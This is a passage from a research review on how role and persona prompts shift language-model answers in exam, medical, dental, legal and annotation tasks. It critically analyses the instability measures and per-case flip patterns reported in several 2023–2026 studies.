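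The gap in returns was 5.63 points for the value investor, who looks for shares that are cheap relative to the company's worth, but only 0.08 for the risk manager. Yet in a separate test, the risk manager's scores were the best predictors of how much the share price would fluctuate. A plausible explanation is that these scores measured the company's risk rather than its outlook. If so, the role changed what the model was assessing as well as its answer, even though every role had the same instruction to give a neutral reading.

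## Experiments with role prompts in medicine and exam questions

The study of company filings measured how far a role moved a score, but nobody knows the correct outlook for a company. Exam questions and many medical cases do have agreed answers, so researchers can count how many predictions a role corrects and how many it makes wrong. Most studies report only the difference between these two numbers, so gains and losses cancel out.

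### Early tests of expert roles

Many prompting guides recommend giving the model a role that suits the question. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice with 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions in subjects from law to physics. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and most of the others were relationships, such as "mother". Prompts included "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer". In the paper's 2024 revision, which covers nine open models, no role led to significantly higher accuracy than the question alone, and some roles lowered it. Roles that matched the subject of the question scored only about 0.4 percentage points higher than roles that did not.

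Individual answers did change, though. For each question, Zheng and colleagues checked whether any role had led to the right answer. Picking the best role for every question would have raised accuracy significantly, but no method of predicting that role in advance did much better than a random choice, and with a Qwen model the methods did worse. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the effect of a role on a factual question may be largely random.

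Picking the best of 162 roles for each question requires knowing the answers, and it gives the model 162 attempts. A model that guessed afresh under each role would almost certainly answer a four-option question correctly at least once, and it would do just as well with 162 copies of the same prompt. The gain from the best role is therefore evidence that answers changed, but not that each question has a role that suits it.

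Later studies found more of a pattern. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, and the exceptions depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the 27 tasks when given the role of an expert in a fairly specific field, and did not get significantly worse on any. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks when given the role of an expert in a very narrow field, and improved on half as many.

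The effect of a role also depends on the type of task. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest description of an expert and 66.3% with the longest. The longest description therefore changed at least 5.3% of the answers. Expert roles improved scores for writing and for extracting information from a text, and a "safety monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. They suggest that a role may make the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

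A role prompt can improve some qualities of an answer while worsening others. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. A general expert prompt barely changed the average score, which was 4.37 with the prompt and 4.39 without it, but depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72. When software chose a specific role for each question, the average rose slightly for questions that asked for advice (from 4.38 to 4.40) and fell for questions that asked for an explanation (from 4.44 to 4.32).

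### Emergency and routine patients

Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested roles on two groups of medical cases. The first was 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain), and the second was 201 routine cases with less urgent symptoms. For each patient, the model had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

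All five models specialize in medicine. Four are versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the fifth is MedGemma-27B. The system prompt assigned the role in one sentence, and everything else stayed the same. The medical roles were an emergency physician, an emergency nurse, and "bold" and "cautious" versions of the physician. The comparison conditions were a "helpful assistant" and no role at all. Each model decided each case once under each condition, at temperature zero.

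The physician and nurse roles raised accuracy on the emergency patients by up to about 20 percentage points but often lowered it on the routine cases by about 10 points. A 20-point gain means the role changed the prediction for at least 293 emergency patients, and a 10-point loss means it changed at least 20 routine predictions. The true numbers could be much higher if the role also made some correct emergency predictions wrong and some wrong routine predictions right. Abdullahi and colleagues do not report how many predictions changed in each direction, although McNemar's test, which they used for statistical significance, requires these counts.

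They do report that the opposing effects cancel out when all the cases are combined, which leaves only a modest improvement. Whether this is so depends on how they combined them, which the paper does not explain. Take a gain of 20 points and a loss of 10. If the two groups count equally, the average change is

(20 − 10) / 2 = +5 points

If every patient counts equally, it is

(1,466 × 20 − 201 × 10) / 1,667 = +16.4 points

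In the second calculation, the losses barely reduce the gain, because there are seven times as many emergency patients. A primary-care clinic relying on either average would see an improvement and adopt a role that made its own triage worse.

A greater tendency to recommend emergency care could explain both results. Medical roles raised the share of cases that a model labelled as emergencies, by as much as 21 percentage points for the smallest HuatuoGPT. A model that recommends emergency care more readily will catch more real emergencies but also send more routine patients to the emergency department. The role may therefore have changed the risk threshold described in the previous section rather than the model's medical knowledge. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the published results do not track how individual patients' labels changed.

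The results for the "cautious" and "bold" roles differed in opposite directions in two models. HuatuoGPT-72B labelled 72% of cases as emergencies in the cautious role and 69% in the bold one, while MedGemma labelled 85% in the cautious role and 87% in the bold one. If roles work by setting a level of risk, these two should have been an easy way to adjust it, but the words are ambiguous. A cautious physician might send more patients to the emergency department to avoid missing a stroke, or fewer to avoid an unnecessary intervention. The differences are also small, and without reruns it is unclear how much is noise.

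The paper also measures a *consistency rate*, the percentage of readable answers in which the label the model writes matches the label to which it assigns the highest probability. Both labels are for the same patient in the same role, so the rate does not measure per-case consistency.

Abdullahi and colleagues found that medical roles lowered the consistency rate by about 20 points for some smaller models on the routine cases. This rate measures how often the label a model writes is also the one it gives the highest probability, so the drop does not mean that 20% of patients received a different label. A model could write "emergency care" for a patient as a physician and "stay at home" as a nurse, and its rate would still be 100% in both roles if it also gave the written label the highest probability each time. The rate would be 0% in both roles if the model always wrote "emergency care"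 but gave "stay at home" the highest probability, even though changing the role changed nothing.

### 41 personas in 48 settings

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, looked directly at which questions a model gets right. They used about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects and 41 personas, including occupations, demographic groups and a no-persona condition. They ran each persona in 48 settings, combining four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). They calculated three measures of instability.

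**Accuracy instability** is the average difference in accuracy between two settings. For a persona p,

I_A(p) = average of |accuracy in setting s − accuracy in setting t|

over all pairs of settings, and the overall figure is the average over personas.

**Outcome instability** measures how much the ranking of the personas changes across settings. Guerra-Solano and Li rank the personas by accuracy in each setting, then calculate the standard deviation of each persona's rank across settings, giving more weight to settings in which the personas' accuracies are further apart. They average the result over personas and multiply it by the average spread in accuracy between personas. The measure is zero if the ranking never changes, and small if it changes only because the personas are almost tied.

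**Question instability** measures how far the sets of correctly answered questions overlap:

I_Q(p) = 1 − (questions right in every setting / questions right in at least one setting)

again averaged over personas.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability (points) | Outcome instability | Question instability | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% | 9.0% |
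| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% | 0.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the steadiest accuracy, with an average difference of only about one point between pairs of settings. But of the questions it got right in at least one setting, it got 57.7% wrong in at least one other.

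The 57.7% is a share of only the questions that the model got right at least once. Their share of all questions cannot be lower than the model's mean accuracy of 67.8% or higher than 100%. Multiplying both limits by 0.577 shows that, for a typical persona, the model got roughly 39% to 58% of all questions right in some settings and wrong in others.

Question instability is calculated here by keeping the persona the same while changing the settings, so it is not the share of answers that changed with the role. The way the question was asked had the largest effect, and temperature generally had the smallest. Instability was similar for all groups of personas, including the baseline group, which contained "a human" and no persona. Much of it must therefore come from the settings rather than from any particular role. In a separate analysis that varied the persona instead, Guerra-Solano and Li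 still found high question instability, even among closely related occupations.

Question instability, like unanimity but unlike pairwise agreement, depends on the number of attempts. Adding settings can only raise it or leave it unchanged, because a question that the model has got right in one setting and wrong in another counts as unstable however the model answers it in later settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, instability was 43.9% with 12 of the settings, 54.1% with 27 and 57.7% with all 48. For a model with an independent 90% chance of getting any question right in any setting, it would be 72% with 12 settings and over 99% with 48. Figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of settings, and preferably the same settings.

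Question instability is also very high for weak models because they guess. A model that guesses among four options in 48 settings will almost certainly get a given question right at least once and wrong at least once, so its question instability will be near 100%. Llama-3.2-1B's 99.96% is close to what guessing would produce.

Unreadable answers also raise the figure, because they count as wrong and a single one stops a question from being right in every setting. For Qwen2.5-7B, only 1.3% of answers were unreadable, but if they fell on questions at random, 47% of questions would have at least one across the 48 settings. The real share is probably lower, since such answers tend to cluster on certain questions. Guerra-Solano and Li show that unreadable answers were too rare to explain the differences in accuracy, but they did not establish how much these answers affect such a strict measure.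 Qwen2.5-14B is better evidence that the instability is real, because its unreadable answers could affect at most about 7% of questions and its question instability was still 52.8%.

Chance accounts for some of the rest. Two thirds of the settings had a temperature above zero, so some answers would have changed if the same prompt had run again. Each model ran only once for each persona and setting, so the number of such answers is unknown.

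Outcome instability can affect which persona a study finds most accurate. Guerra-Solano and Li compared a setting that was stable by their measures with one that was unstable, and found that the most and least accurate personas differed between the two. If a study uses only one setting and reports that lawyer personas outperform chef personas, a different persona may come out ahead when the questions are asked in another format.

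### A dental guideline

*How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) tested four models through their ordinary web interfaces. Vital pulp therapy tries to preserve the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, which a root canal treatment would remove. The 26 yes/no questions came from a European guideline on when and how to use the therapy. Half the runs began with "You are an experienced endodontist" (a specialist in treating the inside of teeth), and the other half gave no role. Two people asked every question under both conditions, three times a day for three days. Because their results agreed closely, the main analysis uses only one person's runs, which gives nine runs per question under each condition.

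The correct answer was "no" for 14 questions and "yes" for 12, so each model had 126 chances to give a *false positive* (a wrong "yes") and 108 chances to give a *false negative* (a wrong "no") under each condition. The table gives the numbers without the role, then with it:

| Model | False positives | False negatives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 → 20 | 0 → 1 | 8.1% → 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14 → 15 | 1 → 5 | 6.4% → 8.5% |
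| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 → 8 | 1 → 0 | 6.0% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 2 | 4 → 11 | 2.6% → 5.6% |

The role reduced DeepSeek's false positives and increased Gemini's false negatives. GPT-5 hardly changed. Across all four models combined, the error rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.6%, but false negatives rose from 6 to 17 while false positives fell from 48 to 45.

A false positive might mean trying to save tissue that is already dead, while a false negative might mean an unnecessary root canal treatment. A dentist who switched to the endodontist prompt because it sounded safer could make false positives less likely with DeepSeek but false negatives more likely with Gemini.

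These shifts are weak evidence, however. None of the changes within a model was statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the role's effect between models (p = 0.079). There were also far fewer questions than answers, so Gemini's seven additional false negatives could all come from one question that flipped in seven of its nine runs. Errors did concentrate on certain questions. In the study's mixed-effects model, the odds of a correct answer were about one-thirteenth as high for a question one standard deviation harder than average. A language model that is right 99% of the time on an average question would then be right about 88% of the time on that harder question, and about 36% of the time on a question two standard deviations harder than average.

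Güngör Us and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between days or times of day, which they describe as short-term stability, though they acknowledge that individual questions could still vary. They ran each question nine times under each condition, enough to calculate rerun disagreement and excess disagreement for every question, but the paper reports neither. With those figures, readers could tell whether the role reversed the answer to one question or slightly changed the answer probabilities for several.

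### Repeated runs on newer models

None of these three experiments reports how often the answer to a case changes when the same role is run again, and the newest model in any of them is GPT-5, tested in autumn 2025. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, October 2026) addresses both gaps, although with only 20 cases. It simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents, each a language model with its own job, discussed published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The chair, an agent running on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, made the final decision, such as to operate now, order more tests first or treat the patient without surgery.

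The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. Only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed. The initial reports on each patient were identical in every run. Each case ran three times per persona.

| Chair | Runs that chose to operate now | Cases in which all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
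| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant personas changed far more decisions than variation between reruns could explain. If the only choice is whether to operate now, the excess disagreement is at least the square of the average shift in probability. The avoidant persona shifted the probability by 55 points on average, so its excess is at least 30 percentage points, compared with at least 13 for the autocratic persona.

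The effect did show in the average here, because nearly all the cases moved in the same direction. By the majority of the three runs, the autocratic persona moved nine cases towards immediate surgery and none away from it, while the avoidant persona moved ten away and none towards it. The consultative persona lowered the overall rate by only 5 points, but the rate rose in five cases and fell in nine. With three runs per case, some of that movement is probably chance.

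Both of the stronger personas also made repeated runs agree more often. Bai and colleagues point out that this is mostly because one decision became so common. The last column shows how often three runs would agree if each drew its decision at random from that chair's overall mix of decisions. Observed agreement is only about 4 points higher than this for the two personas, compared with 25 points higher without a persona.

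One patient was a 75-year-old man with increasing difficulty walking. He had a compressed spinal cord and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Without a persona, three runs gave three different decisions: surgery, treatment without surgery and further tests. With the autocratic chair persona, the model chose surgery every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. In the published report, his surgeons operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse and they later implanted a shunt to drain the fluid.

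The prompts for these personas, which are not job titles, included rules of conduct. The autocratic chair had to decide quickly and reject certain objections, and the avoidant chair had to prefer treatment without surgery, so some of the effect came from following these instructions. When Bai and colleagues replaced the rules with descriptions of personality, the autocratic chair chose to operate now in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, so more than half of each effect remained. The effects were also in the same direction when they switched the chair and deputy to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but they tested only ten cases, with one run each. Even the strongest personas mainly changed the timing of surgery. The chair still planned to operate in at least 88% of runs under every persona.

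Job titles alone may have less influence on recent models. Bai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Stifini and colleagues in which GPT-5 simulated a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment. Giving the model specialist roles changed the wording of its answers but not its decisions.

Some recent models are also fairly steady when only the wording changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical decisions that depend on values, with ten runs of each version at temperature 1. On average, fewer than 9% of runs departed from a model's usual decision after rewording, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reversing the patient's preferences changed many more decisions, as it should. The experiment did not vary the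 model's role, so it does not show whether "physician" and "administrator" still lead to different decisions for the same patient. Testing that would require a similar experiment with several wordings of each role.

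## Why some cases flip and others do not

The same role can reverse a model's decision on one patient and leave it unchanged on another. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction, calls this "case-level heterogeneity". Many of its cases get the same answer under every role-conditioned prompt, while others get conflicting answers. The case's margin explains much of the difference, and a simple model can make this precise.

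### Margin, shift and noise

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no". Let m be the case's margin, s the shift that a role adds and e the noise in a single run. The answer is "yes" if

m + s + e > 0

If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal bell curve with slightly heavier tails, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + s)))

The margin m is the log-odds of "yes" when the prompt has no role. It is positive when "yes" is more likely than "no" and zero when they are equally likely. For a model that reasons before answering, m describes the odds of its final answer over many runs, not the scores of a single token.

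Now take an administrator role with a shift of −0.5 and apply it to two patients:

| | Margin 0.2 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) without the role | 55% | 95% |
| P(yes) with the role | 43% | 92% |
| Most likely answer | changes to "no" | stays "yes" |
| Chance that one run with the role and one without it disagree | 51% | 12% |

The role reverses the most likely answer for the first patient only, although it pushes the predictions for both patients equally hard. Most of the 51% disagreement for the first patient is noise, because two runs of the same prompt would already disagree about 49% of the time. Changing the role adds only 1.5 percentage points.

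Less noise makes the same shift more visible, as in Feng and colleagues' example of two opposed prompts. With no noise, the role flips every case with a margin between 0 and 0.5, and no others. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a case close to this. Models picked 20 genes from a borderline set, and rerunning the same prompt produced very similar lists. But the overlap between lists from two similar wordings of the prompt ranged from almost complete for some models to minimal for others. The wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so some of that change may have been justified.

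### Roles that act more strongly on some cases

Cases that flip tend to be close ones. Yorke found that verdicts changed most often when the judge had only a weak preference, although some clear verdicts changed too. Flips do not all go in the same direction. In the spine surgery experiment, the consultative chair moved some cases towards immediate surgery and others away from it, though part of that movement was probably chance. If a role shifted every case by the same amount, nearly all flips would be close cases, and all would go in the same direction.

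Whether a prediction flips depends partly on how the role interacts with the facts of the case. An administrator role might barely affect predictions for most patients but strongly affect the prediction for one who is medically ready to leave and has nowhere to go. The type of question can also matter. The expert roles that Xiao and colleagues tested, for example, slightly improved advice but made explanations worse.

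The mixed-effects model described earlier lets the shift vary by case, with case i shifting by s + bᵢ. Suppose the shifts still average −0.5 but have a standard deviation of 1.5. The most likely answer then changes for about 58% of cases with a margin of 0.2 and about 5% of cases with a margin of 3, so a large margin makes a flip less likely but doesn't rule it out. About 32% of cases with a margin of −0.2 also flip from "no" to "yes", which could not happen with a constant negative shift.

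A case may have a small margin because experts disagree about it, because it lacks information that would settle it, or because the model does not know the answer. It may also be close only for that particular model.

### Cases that divide people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether models disagree about the same cases as people do. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and a yes/no question about each text, such as whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers and 13 language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the texts independently using the same written instructions.

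Some speeches were easy to classify, such as one in which the speaker asked what climate change was if not a risk to development, security and peace. In another speech, which Nakamura and colleagues class as ambiguous, the speaker mentioned "possible security implications" in passing in a list of development goals.

In the seven studies where the three researchers labelling the texts agreed most, two models picked at random gave different labels 7.5% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. In the other seven studies, the figures were 8.5% and 24%. Most models were also significantly more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on texts that divided people, which is the most direct evidence here about per-case consistency. The 165 online workers who labelled a selection of the texts also disagreed more on those that divided the models, so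 the pattern does not depend only on the three researchers' judgment.

Nakamura and colleagues also report that models agree less with people when people disagree with each other. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a similar result for 14 questions about leanings in legal philosophy. The five questions on which human annotators agreed most (76% to 81%) were also the five with the most agreement between models and humans (75% to 79%). Agreement with people is weaker evidence than agreement between models, because disagreement among people automatically limits it. If three people split two to one, even a perfectly consistent model can agree with at most two of them. Models can still agree fully with each other, however much people disagree.

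Cases where the decision changes with the role also tend to be ones that people disagree about. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one model five content-moderator roles, with priorities such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following the law. In each role, the model decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 items from a hate-speech dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement among the human annotators averaged about 0.76 for items where the model's decision varied by role and 0.40 for items where it didn't.

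That difference is large, but it predicts individual items poorly. Human disagreement was high for a third of the items. A rule based on the roles' decisions and reasoning caught 85% of these, but only 40% of the items it flagged had high human disagreement, barely better than the 33% expected from random flagging. One reason is that the roles split on about three quarters of all items, including many that people found easy.

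Questions with a fixed answer flip as well as contestable ones. In the experiments by Kamal and colleagues, the mean modal share across prompt changes was 0.85 for questions with a fixed answer and 0.79 for questions about opinions and values. Without the prompts that reordered the options, the averages rise to 0.91 and 0.86. When the only change was replacing words with near-synonyms, the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.938 and 0.933.

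### Missing rules and missing facts

People may disagree about a case because nobody has told them how to decide it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their tasks, deciding whether advice given to American leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases.

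Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance, much as kappa does. With the longer instructions, alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Alpha between people and models rose for most of the recent models, and reached 0.54 to 0.64 for several of them. Two older models with 7 billion parameters did worse with the longer instructions.

The human coders may have improved partly through practice, because they had already labelled the same texts and one of them had written the new rules. The models had no practice, so their improvement is better evidence that the rules helped. A rule that settles a case moves its margin away from zero. However, the experiment measured agreement between models and people, not whether each model's own answers became steadier. Nakamura and colleagues also found that once the rules were clear, techniques such as assigning a role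 made relatively little difference to agreement.

A case can also lack facts. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025), Landon, Savage and colleagues wrote four short hospital cases about decisions where guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ. In spring 2025 they gave each case to six models five times. Every prompt began by telling the model it was an expert hospitalist, a doctor who looks after inpatients.

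| Decision | Usual answers of the six models | Models with the same answer in all five runs | Lowest modal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a patient with borderline haemoglobin | 4 yes, 2 no | 2 | 0.6 |
| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer | 3 yes, 3 no | 2 | 0.6 |
| Discharge a patient despite a worse kidney test | 3 yes, 3 no | 4 | 0.8 |
| Use a temporary blood thinner around a procedure | 1 yes, 5 no | 4 | 0.6 |

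In half of the 24 combinations of model and case, at least one run differed from the others. Five runs are too few to say much about any one combination.

The transfusion case suggests how a missing fact could cause flips. The patient has heart failure, and his haemoglobin has fallen to 6.9, just below the usual threshold of 7. The case description omits whether he has symptoms, yet Landon and colleagues list a lack of symptoms among the main considerations for four of the six models. If a model treats him as symptom-free in one run but not in the next, its decision may change. Landon and colleagues suspect that the brief descriptions added to the variation, and note that the models often failed to request more context. They did not repeat the experiment with fuller records, so this explanation remains untested.

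### Not knowing the answer

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge gives the options nearly equal scores, so small changes can alter which one it picks. This is probably why the weakest model in Guerra-Solano and Li's exam experiment was so unstable.

But a model that has learned something false can still give consistent answers. In the discharge case, Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury and recommended keeping the patient in hospital in all five runs. Its margin was large because of the mistake. Flips are therefore a better sign of missing knowledge than of learned errors.

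Models can also flip on questions they seem to understand well. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked a legal expert to review pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions about the same dispute. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to each argument. One dispute depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary, and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others.

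### Instability peculiar to one model

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme based their questions on 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, each with one dissenting judge. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, changed the names and left out who had won. The researchers then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per question at temperature zero. They called a question unstable for a model if its 20 answers were not all the same.

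By that definition, 10.6% of the questions were unstable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, so the rates are history. The more lasting question is whether the same disputes were unstable for all three. The diagram of overlaps in the paper makes it possible to compare the observed counts with those that would arise if the models' instability were independent:

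| Questions unstable for | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 133 | 108 |
| Gemini and Claude | 36 | 27 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 35 | 23 |
| All three models | 24 | 11.5 |
| None of the models | 160 | 126 |

(The counts for two models include the 24 questions that were unstable for all three.)

The cases on which different models are unstable overlap only slightly more than chance would produce. The correlations between the models' modal shares (how often each model gave its most common answer) were only 0.12 to 0.18, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that most instability is specific to the model. The models agreed far more about who should win, with each pair choosing the same party in 70% to 79% of disputes.

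This seems to conflict with the evidence that models struggle with the same texts. One likely reason is that every one of the 500 questions had already divided a panel of judges. Suppose that each model's margin on a question is the sum of a part that all models share and a part peculiar to that model. The correlation between two models' margins is then

shared variance / (shared variance + peculiar variance)

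If the shared part has a standard deviation of 3 across all lawsuits and the part specific to each model has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 9/10. If the standard deviation of the shared part is only 0.5 among the hard lawsuits, the correlation among them falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, although the models have not changed. Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, drew their texts at random, so their sample included easy ones. Both results could therefore be right, because models may largely agree about which cases are hard but flip on different hard cases. A set of unanimous court decisions would have tested this, but the legal study did not include one.

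Instability on legal questions persisted after the 2024 models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, an early reasoning model whose temperature was fixed at 1, and found it unstable on 14 of 50 questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of more recent models on hard legal questions from real cases. All of them were unstable when the order of the parties or arguments changed, although that order has no legal relevance.

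In the hospital cases, which decisions were unstable also depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answer every time about the blood thinner after the ulcer but split three to two on the transfusion, while o1 did the reverse. The six models divided evenly on the discharge decision, as doctors might, but four never changed their answer and the other two did so only once. Models can therefore disagree with each other about a case even when each one almost always gives the same answer.

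In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found equally uneven results in the grading of model answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict.

| Judge | Mean | Median | Highest | Questions with no departures | Questions above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
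| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 4% | 46% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 6% | 56% | 10 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

Hardly any of the questions were close to the mean. Most were much more consistent, and a few were close to random. (The rate can exceed 50% because the judges could also call a tie.) The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so some departures may come from a bias toward whichever answer came first.

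The gap in score between the two answers explains part of this pattern. The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and many of the pairs with nearly equal scores had high flip rates. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons and generally made the verdicts less consistent, especially on questions that were already borderline.

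Yagubyan concludes that the type of task matters much more than the judge, but the evidence for this is weak. Task category explains about 31% of the variance in flip rates, and the judge explains almost none. With ten categories and only 29 questions, however, random category labels would explain between 16% and 32% of the variance on average, depending on how closely the two judges' rates matched. The near-zero figure for the judges shows only that their average flip rates were similar. They may still have flipped on different questions, and their rates within categories did differ, at 39% and 22% on coding, 11% and 32% on reasoning, and 0% and 27% on ethics. Each of these categories has only two or three questions, so the exact figures mean little, but they give no reason to think that questions that are unstable for one judge would also be unstable for another.

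### Inside the model

Two papers from 2026 look for the cause in the model's calculations. As a prompt passes through a language model, each layer converts it into a new list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare the hidden states of two prompts that mean the same thing. Let Δh be the difference between them, and let g be the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability of the correct answer responds to a small change in each number. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line over short distances, gives

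change in ln P ≈ g · Δh

This product cannot be larger than the lengths of the two lists multiplied together:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

If ‖g‖ is 0.1 and ‖Δh‖ is 5, the limit is 0.5. A probability of 0.90 could then fall as low as 0.55. It could also stay at 0.90 if the hidden state moves in a direction that does not affect the answer.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the internal vectors for equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu argue that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, so nothing guarantees the same answer, whereas an image classifier mostly pulls pictures of the same class closer together. But the distances in the two models aren't directly comparable. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, which limits the distance between them to 2, so the language model's 70 must come from vectors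 that weren't rescaled. Some of the growth may occur simply because the numbers in the vectors get larger in later layers.

When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell consistently. This confirms that the difference matters, though the result is expected, since making the internal states the same should make the answers more alike. They also found that the prompt template usually explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. A template can have this effect without changing which option wins if it raises the scores of all the options equally.

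Their limit is of little use for predicting individual flips. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore, but both are averages over many questions. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The distances may not even rank types of prompt change correctly. In one of their models, typing errors moved the hidden state further than errors in spacing, capitalization and punctuation did. Kamal and colleagues found that spelling mistakes changed fewer answers than format changes did, although they used different models and a broader set of format changes.

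Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break the answer itself into parts. They start from the log-odds of the correct answer and measure how these change when they hide different words of the question and options. The *interaction* of two words is the effect that appears only when both are visible:

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

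where v is the log-odds with only the listed words visible. Suppose v is −1 with both words hidden, −0.8 with only the first visible, −0.9 with only the second and 1.5 with both. The words separately add 0.2 and 0.1, and their interaction adds 2.2, which together bring −1 up to 1.5. The same method extends to larger groups of words, and the effects always add up to the log-odds. This would be true of any function, so it does not show that the model reasons in these units. The more informative finding is that a small share of the interactions, about 3% to 5%, is enough to reproduce the output closely.

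One question in the study asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Capitalizing "Answers" as "ANSWERS" in the template changed the model's prediction from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

In the data, when the answer changed between two templates, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed similar in both sign and size. But most of the important interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. This is possible because the answer depends on whether the margin, the sum of the interactions, is above or below zero. Large changes in individual interactions can cancel out, or can leave a large margin on the same side of zero.

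Qin and colleagues turned these changes into a sensitivity score for 50 open models. The score runs from 0, if no interaction changes, to 2, if they all reverse. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still scored 1.27, and the least steady, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. Larger models and models tuned to follow instructions scored lower, and adding a single worked example to the prompt lowered scores substantially. Model size, tuning and the worked example mainly steadied interactions between a few words. Interactions among many words were already the most sensitive and improved least, which suggests that decisions that depend on a combination of many facts could be especially fragile. The main experiments used short multiple-choice questions, so they did not test this on anything like a patient's record.

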